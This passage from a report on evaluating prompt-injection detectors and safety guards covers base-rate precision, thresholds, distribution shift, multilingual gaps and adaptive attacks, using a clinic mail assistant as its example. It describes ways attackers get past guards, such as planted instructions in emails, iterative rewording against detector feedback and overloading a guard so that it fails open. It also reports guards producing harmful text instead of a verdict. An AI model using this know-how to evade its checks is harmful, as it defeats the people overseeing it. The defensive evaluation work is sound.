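When attacks are ten times as common, half the alarms are real. The company's staff would find the guard much more trustworthy, although its error rates are the same and it now misses 25 attacks a day instead of two or three. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth (last row) has nearly the same effect on precision, but that takes a better guard, since raising the threshold would also lower recall. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on scams that use faked voices and video, works through a similar example and recommends reporting precision for a range of attack rates, because deployers rarely know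 the true one.

Published precision figures usually come from tests with a far higher share of attacks than a clinic would see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In test sets that mixed harmless and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad. PIGuard had a precision of 79% in Mozilla.ai's email test, where half the emails were attacks. With the same recall and false positive rate but one attack per thousand texts, its precision would be about 0.4%, or some 270 false alarms for each attack it caught.

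Shire and Kim's detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data. They calculated that its precision was 89% when one text in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was.

AlignmentCheck, LlamaFirewall's scanner for agents' actions, has the same difficulty. Abbasi and colleagues ran its prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, over recorded AgentDojo runs. It ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.930, but if 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. With the error rates from Meta's private test of AlignmentCheck, about 40% of alarms would be real at the same attack rate. Meta used a different model and different attacks, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap.

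A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, depends on the harmless texts it reads as well as on the attacks. For one detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when 2% of runs were attacks, depending only on how many of the harmless runs were difficult. A clinic that receives many letters containing instructions will probably get more false alarms than one that receives mostly thank-you notes.

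### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each mistake

Suppose the company raised its threshold so that the guard flagged 0.1% of harmless texts instead of 1%, but recall fell from 97.5% to 80%. Each day, the guard would raise about 900 fewer false alarms and miss 17 or 18 more attacks. The change would be worthwhile only if one missed attack did less harm than about 51 false alarms.

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If a receptionist spends a minute on each false alarm, 51 of them cost less than an hour's wages. One email that tricks the assistant into sending out patients' records would cost far more, so the company should keep the lower threshold. If the system discards flagged messages unread, the 51 false alarms might include a message from a patient describing chest pain, and the higher threshold could be better.

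Artificial Analysis advises clinical tools to favour recall and accept more false alarms, and social platforms and creative tools to do the opposite. Favouring recall makes sense for a guard that checks medical advice before a patient reads it, but the case is weaker for a guard on incoming mail, where blocking a harmless message can also hurt someone.

### Long documents and long tasks

When the software splits a long document into segments for Prompt Guard 2, each segment is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment has a probability F of triggering one, independently of the others, the probability that a harmless document of *n* segments gets flagged is

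1 − (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>.

With F at 1%, a 20-segment document has about an 18% chance of causing a false alarm. Twenty segments hold roughly 8,000 words, which is a long but not unusual medical file. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole document at 1%, the clinic would have to allow only 0.05% per segment, and the higher threshold this requires would let more attacks through. Longer documents don't make attacks correspondingly easier to catch, because a planted instruction may occupy only one of the 20 segments.

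The segments of one document share an author, a format and a vocabulary, so the detector's errors on them will tend to cluster. It may flag half the segments of one unusual file and none in most others. The share of documents flagged would then be lower than 18%, but the detector would keep flagging the same kinds of file.

False alarms also build up when an agent reads several tool results in one task. Liu ran the tool calls that solve AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with no attack present, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's tool results.

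| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tasks averaged three or four tool results each. At that length, the formula predicts that ProtectAI's detector would block about 71% of tasks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 about 2%, so the independence assumption works quite well here for both. A false positive rate that looks tolerable for single texts can make an agent nearly useless, so the clinic should measure how many complete tasks a detector interrupts.

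### Repeated attempts

An attacker can improve the odds of success by trying repeatedly. With a recall of 97.5%, the detector misses 2.5% of attacks. If 50 tries were independent, the chance that at least one got past the detector would be 1 − 0.975<sup>50</sup>, or about 72%.

The 72% is neither an upper nor a lower limit, because real tries are not independent. The detector gives the same text the same score every time, so someone who sends one email 50 times gains nothing after the first. The 2.5% miss rate is also an average over many different attacks, and may include some that the detector nearly always misses and many that it nearly always catches. An attacker who keeps sending close variants of an easily caught message could fail all 50 times, while one who learns from each failure could succeed much sooner than the formula suggests.

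Even then, the attacker has only got past the detector. Shire and Kim count this as a success in their benchmark because they want to test the detector alone, but they note that the main model may not act on the text. If the clinic's assistant and mail server each stop half of the attacks that reach them, as in the earlier example, the success rate per try is 2.5% × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is about 27%.

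The failed attempts also help the clinic. Fifty attempts at this recall would set off about 49 alarms, and if they all come from one patient's account, the clinic can suspend that account long before the last attempt. Emails from 50 different addresses are harder to connect.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

*Designing Realtime Guardrails*, documentation from Arize, which sells monitoring tools, distinguishes checks that run before a request goes through from checks that run afterwards. Checks that run beforehand can block or rewrite the text but delay every request, while those that run afterwards can only measure what happened. The clinic has four main ways to respond to an alarm.

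| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Block the text or stop the task | The user loses a message or has to do the task by hand | The attack fails |
| Remove the passage | The assistant works from an incomplete text | The attack fails if the software removes all of it |
| Ask a person | Someone spends a minute or so reading | The attack fails if the person judges correctly |
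| Log it | Almost nothing | The attack continues, but staff may discover it later |

Blocking suits cases where a mistake is easy to correct. If a clinic's guard model blocks a harmless chat message, the patient can rephrase it or phone the clinic. But patients may not know when their email has been blocked, so the clinic should instead move flagged emails to a folder that the receptionist reads.

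Removing only the suspicious passage lets the assistant finish its work, but a false alarm can delete something important. If a hospital writes to tell the clinic to stop a drug and the detector wrongly flags that sentence as a planted instruction, the assistant's summary will omit it.

Asking a person is the most accurate response when alarms are few. The company in the first example would have about 1,100 alarms a day, or more than 18 hours of work at a minute each. If ten alarms in eleven are false, people may also start approving them without reading, so the human check would add delay but little safety. *Evaluating Deception* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger share of the cases. It notes that more false alarms can be acceptable for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. The clinic could ask the receptionist only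 when the assistant is about to send records outside, and log the other alarms.

A sensible way to begin is for the clinic to run a new guard for a few weeks with logging only, read what it flags, and choose a threshold from the results. The guard blocks nothing during that time, so the assistant should not yet have permission to send mail on its own.

### When the guard itself breaks down

A guard can crash, take too long to answer, or return something the software can't interpret. The deployer has to decide beforehand what happens to the text the guard was supposed to check. A system that fails open lets the text through unchecked, while one that fails closed holds it back until the guard works again.

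Failing open keeps the service running but gives an attacker a reason to make the guard fail, for example by overloading it. It can also leave the clinic unprotected for weeks if nobody notices that the guard has stopped. Failing closed prevents attackers from bypassing the guard this way, but the same overload would then stop the assistant for everyone.

If the guard fails, the clinic can apply different rules to different tasks. The assistant can go on answering questions about opening hours, because little can go wrong. Tool calls that send records out or cancel appointments should wait until the guard is working again. If the guard is down for an hour, the assistant could still draft replies to the mail and leave the receptionist to send them. The software should notify someone straight away, whether a task continues or waits.

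### Speed, computing power and price

Meta measured how long Prompt Guard 2 takes to check a full 512-token text on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre processor. The 86-million-parameter version takes 92.4 milliseconds and the 22-million-parameter version takes 19.3. Users wouldn't notice either delay in a chat. Checking 100,000 such texts one after another would take the larger model a little over two and a half hours and the smaller one about 32 minutes, so one processor could easily handle the company's daily traffic.

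Long documents take more processor time. If every text had 20 segments, the larger model would need about 51 hours of processor time for each day's texts and the smaller one nearly 11. Processing several segments together would reduce both figures. For a single clinic with a few dozen messages a day, the computing cost of a small classifier is negligible, and the classifier may not need a data-centre processor.

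When the guard runs also affects how long people wait. Artificial Analysis points out that an input check can often run before or alongside the main model. If both run at the same time, and the assistant takes three seconds to write a reply while the guard finishes in a tenth of a second, the check adds no delay. The software discards the reply if the guard flags the input.

*Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, gives prices for Jev and for Clef, a similar model from the internet company Cloudflare. Checking ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev and $614,000 with Clef. At the same prices, checking 100,000 texts a day would cost about $930 or $6,140 a year. These figures are for requests of at most 1,000 characters. The cost rises in proportion to length, so a company that screens medical letters should expect to pay more.

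*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril and two colleagues at the software company Red Hat, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own guards on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat sells an AI platform, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its choice of hardware, text lengths and number of simultaneous requests could each change which option looks cheaper. A deployer can use the comparison as a list of what to measure, but should repeat the measurements on its own traffic before buying anything.

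Guards that reason in writing use much more computing power than small classifiers. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. That figure is a peak, not the typical share, because OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computing power for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

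### A fast classifier before a slow model

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces this expense by using small, high-recall classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. If *b* is the share of texts that the fast classifier passes on, the average cost per text is

cost = cost of a fast check + *b* × cost of a slow check.

If a fast classifier checks every text and passes 1% on to a slow check, the slow checks make up half of the total cost when each costs 100 times as much as a fast one. If the classifier passes on 5%, they make up half when each costs 20 times as much.

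The second check also removes many false alarms. In the company's example, the fast classifier sends about 1,100 texts a day to the slow model. If the slow model confirms 90% of the real attacks among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless texts, the company gets about 88 real alarms and 50 false ones. Almost two thirds of its alarms are now real, compared with one in eleven before. But the system misses about 12 attacks a day instead of two or three, because an attack has to trigger both checks to cause an alarm. The company could catch some of these by lowering the fast classifier's threshold and paying for more slow checks.

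The slow model can't catch an attack that it never sees, so a poorly chosen fast classifier can make the pair miss many attacks. *Escalate or Close* tested this by letting cheaper programs choose which fifth of web traffic Jev would examine. Jev alone flagged 99% of one kind of attack. With a simple set of rules in front of it, the combination flagged 97%, but with a classifier based on short character or word sequences it flagged only 19%. The same rules did badly on attempts to get around a login. They gave 80% of these attempts a score of zero, as they did most harmless traffic, and the combination flagged only 29%. Web attacks differ from planted instructions, but a deployer of language models should test its own pair of checks in this way on each kind of attack.

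A probe can also serve as the fast check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a probe screened text before a more expensive language-model classifier. The combination achieved most of the language model's performance and cost little more than the probe alone.

The slow check still delays whatever it examines. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so that users get their reply at once and the company can intervene if the check later finds a problem. That would suit a chat about opening hours but not advice about doses, because a patient may act on the advice before the check finishes.

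## Performance on inputs unlike the training data

Guards often perform much worse in deployment than in their developers' tests because of distribution shift, meaning the inputs they receive differ from their training data.

Suppose a developer trains an injection detector on two collections, one of harmless office emails and one of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. Every email has a subject line and a signature, and none of the attacks do. The detector can score perfectly by treating anything that looks like an email as harmless. Testing it on more examples from the same two collections won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. The detector would miss every planted instruction at the clinic, because they arrive by email.

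### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin, who works at the AI-security company Zenity, measured how much such shortcuts might matter. The study combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks and planted instructions. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, which encourages shortcuts. Fomin trained probes on the hidden states of four open models.

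The usual test, five-fold cross-validation, mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture into five parts, and trains on four parts to predict the fifth. The probe therefore trains on examples from every dataset in the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher instead trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out:

result for dataset *i* = performance on D<sub>i</sub> of a probe trained on all the data except D<sub>i</sub>.

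Fomin repeated this for each dataset, after merging one very small dataset into a similar one, and pooled the predictions. The table gives the AUC (also called the AUROC), which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text.

| Model the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
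| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which the harmless text scored higher than the attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1 to 25 points on the six where Fomin could compare the two kinds of test.

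One of those six is a collection of harmless business emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, while a probe trained without any Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%, though the two figures come from different samples of the emails. The clinic's situation is like the second probe's, because no public dataset contains the clinic's mail.

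It is also hard to predict how well a probe will work on a new dataset. When Fomin left out of training InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench separately, the Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. With both left out, the probe had trained on no dataset devoted to harmful requests, and its recall on the two together fell from 71% to 45%.

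### What the probes had learned

A classifier reading the same hidden states could name the dataset a text came from 89% of the time, when guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The information needed for a shortcut was therefore easy to find. To see whether the probes relied on it, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For each feature, Fomin compared the weight *w* that a probe gave it with and without each dataset:

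r = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of w(trained without dataset *i*) / w(trained on everything).

A feature with an r near 1 matters whichever dataset is missing, while the usefulness of a feature with a low or negative r depends on one particular dataset, so it is probably a shortcut. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had an r of 0.5 or less. That count falls to 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

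Removing the 14 features hardly changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular shortcuts caused the drop.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies: training the probe to hide which dataset a text came from, deleting the directions in the hidden states that identify datasets, three ways of reweighting the examples, balancing attacks against harmless texts, and deleting the shortcut features. The overall effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap. Deleting the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy on one set of planted instructions by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the signals for "comes from this dataset" and "is an attack" partly overlap,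 which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. Fomin tried a limited range of settings, so a better-tuned remedy might still work.

### Released guards on the same data

Fomin then ran several downloadable guards on the collection. The table gives the share of each kind of text that they flagged.

| Guard | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
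| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard does very well on plainly harmful requests, which Meta built it to catch, but badly on attacks that depend on who is giving the instruction. Deepset's detector flags nearly every input, so it catches nearly every attack. ProtectAI's 8% agrees with an older test in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), where its detector caught under 9% of the injections from the BIPIA benchmark. Mozilla.ai, also using BIPIA, measured 58% in emails and 4% in tables, so detection can depend heavily on the document's format.

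The probe's advantage depends on how many false alarms the clinic can accept. When its threshold was set to flag 3% of harmless texts, the same rate as Llama Guard, the probe caught 60% of indirect injections, more than twice Llama Guard's share. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. A clinic that can tolerate very few false alarms would therefore do better with Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier, at least on this data.

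A general model acting as judge was even less predictable. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four differently worded prompts, and it caught between 11% and 93% of the indirect injections, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that led it to catch 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

#### Why Meta's figures are so much better

Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in Meta's private test and 48.5% in Fomin's. Both figures can be right, because Meta set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts, while Fomin kept the default of 0.5, which flagged fewer harmless texts and presumably fewer attacks. Fomin's jailbreaks also include role-play and other approaches that don't always contain the explicit commands to override instructions that Meta trained the detector to find, so Prompt Guard 2 may not be designed to catch them.

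The choice of data and threshold can also produce a high detection rate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested the same model on another public set of jailbreaks. At a threshold of 0.004, the model caught 99% of them but also flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in that set.

Meta reported an 81% reduction in successful attacks on agents, counting attacks that achieved their goal in AgentDojo, where most of the attack texts contain explicit overrides. Fomin instead counted how many texts the detector flagged, using BIPIA and a set of attack emails from a Microsoft challenge. Fomin's 37% is probably the better guide for a clinic worried about plainly worded requests in its mail, though neither test used mail like a clinic's.

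### Public prompts and newly written ones

Content guards can also do worse on unfamiliar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

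Accuracy is misleading here because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The last two columns below therefore estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught. The estimates use Young's overall results and assume that each guard handled the 10 new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general.

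| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

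The three guards that did best on public prompts really got much worse. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught nearly the same small share of harmful prompts in both sets. Almost all of its drop therefore comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

It seems wrong to judge guards mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, as Young does in favouring Granite Guardian 3.2. That version's performance dropped little because it caught only half of the harmful public prompts to begin with, and it labelled only 66% of the harmless prompts correctly. Version 3.3 did about as well on the new prompts, given a margin of error of about eight points, and far better on the public ones.

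It is unclear why the strongest guards' performance fell so far. Their developers may have trained them on some of the public prompts, but Young could not confirm this. The new prompts are also harder, because Young wrote them to be less explicit than the public ones, and some are borderline cases that a policy might not forbid. Separating the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty would require new prompts that are as explicit as the public ones.

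Young also found that two guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Young considers this especially dangerous because a safety tool is then producing harmful text. At the clinic, patients would never see that text if the software checked the guard's output only for a verdict, but the software needs to treat a missing verdict as a guard failure.

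### Detectors that are confident when wrong

A threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. In Fomin's data, the best threshold for the probe varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. To test thresholds that are chosen once and kept, Biswas set each of three detectors to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts typed directly to a model, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of text. Each cell shows the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless texts flagged.

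| Kind of attack | ProtectAI, version 2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | Prompt Guard 2, 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Harmful content planted in documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Changes of behaviour planted in documents | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |

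The last row covers instructions that change what the model does without adding anything harmful, such as making it answer in another language. All three detectors missed most of these. ProtectAI's detector flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the documents with attacks, so on this data it did worse than guessing.

Some of the misses may have occurred because the detector never received the planted instruction. Biswas put each instruction at the end of its document and cut every text at 512 tokens, which would have removed the instruction from any longer document. Splitting long texts into segments, as Meta advises, avoids this.

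Biswas's main concern is how certain the detectors were when they missed an attack. If *p* is a detector's score for a text, the study's severity measure is

S = the average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks.

S was at least 0.99 wherever Biswas could calculate it, largely because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack is one whose score p is below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, 1 − p is above 0.996 for every miss.

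Biswas also reports average scores, which support the same conclusion and don't depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave an average score of about 0.09 to all the documents with planted harmful content, including the ones it caught, and about 0.003 to those with planted changes of behaviour. A score of 0.003 suggests that a text is almost certainly harmless, but all these documents contained an attack.

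Calibration error, the usual check on whether scores can serve as probabilities, would have missed this. It compares the average score in each group of similarly scored texts with the share of that group that are attacks. On the documents with planted harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low calibration error of 0.062. But only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that scored every document zero would have had an error of about 0.072.

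Sending doubtful texts to a slower model also helps less, because the fast classifier scores most of these real attacks as low as ordinary mail and would not forward them.

The attacks that a detector missed worked roughly as often as those it caught. Biswas gave the documents with planted instructions to two small open Qwen models and asked for a summary, with no other protection. The instructions worked about 41% of the time on one model and 43% on the other. Of the attacks that succeeded, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60% on one model and 53% on the other, and the smaller version had missed almost all. Stronger models would probably follow fewer of these instructions.

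A detector that does poorly at a fixed threshold may still be good at telling attacks from harmless documents. Biswas also used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the planted changes of behaviour, but its AUROC on them was 0.909, so it usually gave the attacks higher scores than the harmless documents. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, well below the 1% Biswas had aimed for. If the clinic reset the threshold using documents like its own, it could catch more attacks with this judge. Resetting the threshold would help far less with ProtectAI's detector, which ranked the documents no better than chance.

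### Harmless text that contains attack-like words

A detector can also learn to treat particular words as signs of attack. Li and Liu say that the word "cancel" can trigger detectors, but a clinic's patients use it every day.

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by how often they appear in known attacks and in harmless text, and picked out those that rank much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them. Because the sentences are harmless, any alarm they trigger is false.

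In 2024 tests, Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of harmless sentences containing words common in prompt injections, and Deepset's detector flagged 95%. ProtectAI's detector flagged 24% of the sentences with one such word and 54% of those with three. The larger Prompt Guard 2 does better, flagging 19% in Biswas's test even with the very low threshold of 0.004.

To remedy this, Li and Liu fed a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged had to reflect a learned bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences around such tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it wrongly flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and its recall on attacks rose from 76% to 77%.

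This detector, later renamed PIGuard, still wrongly flagged many harmless tool results from AgentDojo in Liu's tests, described earlier. A detector can therefore learn not to flag alarming words in ordinary sentences and still raise many false alarms on text in a format that was rare in its training data. Shire and Kim's detector had a similar problem with harmless prompts on subjects close to security.

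Content guards react much less to the words in NotInject, presumably because they look for harmful subjects. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Reconstructed* that Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% of the sentences with three such words and Granite Guardian flagged 10.6%. These guards did worse on PHTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Qwen3Guard's largest version flagged about 20% of these questions, WildGuard 23%, and Llama Guard 3 only 5%.

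The user's question can also affect a guard's verdict on the reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. The share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe questions. At the clinic, the guard could block a kind and sensible answer to a patient who has just mentioned suicide. The guard still needs the question for context, so the clinic should include such conversations when it tests the guard.

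Lek and colleagues designed their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, to rely less on such cues. Most guards predict a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard works in the other direction, masking parts of the text and measuring how well it can reconstruct them under each label:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. Because every word contributes to the score, one alarming word should count for less. The guard flagged none of the NotInject sentences and 12% of the PHTest questions, and its verdict on a safe reply changed with the question in only 6% of cases. Its average F1 on six other test sets was 84.9, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8, so reducing false alarms did not lower overall accuracy. However, the guard has to process each text several times, and most of the test text was in English.

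### Other languages

Guards trained mostly on English can do much worse in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. Health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote questions, which language models turned into written policies and into conversations where an assistant either followed the policy or broke it. The researchers used Google Translate to produce the versions in African languages and discarded poor translations. The table gives F1 scores.

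| Guard | All in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The guards with fixed categories score poorly even in English, partly because their categories don't match the policies in the test. PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages, is the only guard here that did no worse outside English. But it scored well below gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in every column, so a small drop outside English is again a poor reason to choose a guard. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better when the policy stayed in English, which would also save the clinic from translating it.

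Translation errors may explain some of the drop. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, and the researchers relied on automatic quality scores for the rest. Patients who write in these languages may also mix in English or use local expressions, which probably appear less often in machine-translated conversations.

This weakness has shrunk in the strongest chat models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of harmful requests in ten languages on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used languages such as English and Chinese. The test did not include guards, so a clinic cannot infer from these results that its guard works in Swahili.

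## Performance against attackers who adapt, and the effect of publishing the guard

A guard's performance can fall sharply on unfamiliar text even when nobody is trying to evade it. An adaptive attacker deliberately changes their attempts in response to the defence. For example, a patient whose message gets blocked might reword and resend it until a version gets through. Fomin treats unfamiliar text and deliberate evasion as separate problems, each needing its own test.

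In most published tests of guards, researchers run the guard once on a fixed set of attacks and count how many it catches. Shire and Kim say their benchmark works this way, with a simulated attacker that draws on six types of attack, gets no feedback from the detector and never changes approach.

A fixed test measures an average, whereas an adaptive attacker is looking for an exception. If s(a) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

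fixed result = the average of s(a) over the attacks in the test set,

adaptive result = the largest s(a) among all the attacks the attacker has time to try.

A defence that stops 999 of the 1,000 attacks in a fixed test set has an attack success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who finds the remaining attack, or another that works, can use it until somebody notices. The success rate is weak evidence of how long an attacker would take to find one.

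AgentDojo's standard attacks rarely work on some strong models even without a guard, so a good result against a fixed set of attacks may not be due to the guard. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, attacks that adapted to the defence regained a meaningful success rate against most of the defences that had stopped the standard attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known study of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

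Four of the twelve defenses were detectors that screen a model's input or output. An automated attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

These figures count the goals the attacker eventually achieved, and it could make many attempts at each one, so they don't mean that nine in ten hostile messages get past a detector. Prompt Guard 2 can therefore catch 97.5% of a fixed collection of jailbreaks, as it did in Meta's private test, and still fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

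The conditions also favoured the automated attacker, which received the detector's score and verdict after each attempt. A patient using the clinic's web page would learn at most that the assistant had refused. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much work it would take, so they assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power.

People succeeded with less information in an online competition run by Nasr and colleagues, where more than 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario tested. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the two, the automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. The participants' figure combines the results of hundreds of people competing for prizes, so a single stranger emailing the clinic would probably do much worse.

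Later studies had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on an agent running Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, while the fixed attacks covered 420, so the adaptive success rate over all cases would probably be lower. *PIArena* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones, and warns that testing only on fixed templates gives "a false sense of security".

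Some newer guards may hold up better. *SelfGrader* (2026), which describes a jailbreak detector, reports stable results under several adaptive attacks, including one that got past Prompt Guard 93% of the time. But most of the twelve defences had also done well in their developers' reported tests before outsiders attacked them.

Meta acknowledges the problem. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the detector's model card, warns that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to bypass it.

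### What detectors still stop

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because they are fairly easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Many attacks on the clinic could be of this kind. A bored patient may paste in a jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails. Someone who sends the same planted instruction to thousands of businesses has no reason to study this clinic's detector. A fixed test is a reasonable guide to how well the detector handles such attacks, if the test's examples resemble them.

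In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested guards against more than ten known kinds of jailbreak aimed at three older chat models. Llama Guard 4 caught between 69% and 73% of the attempts when it checked both requests and replies. Prompt Guard, which checked only requests, caught between 53% and 59%. Neither guard would be enough on its own, but the clinic would much rather face the roughly three attacks in ten that Llama Guard 4 missed than all ten.

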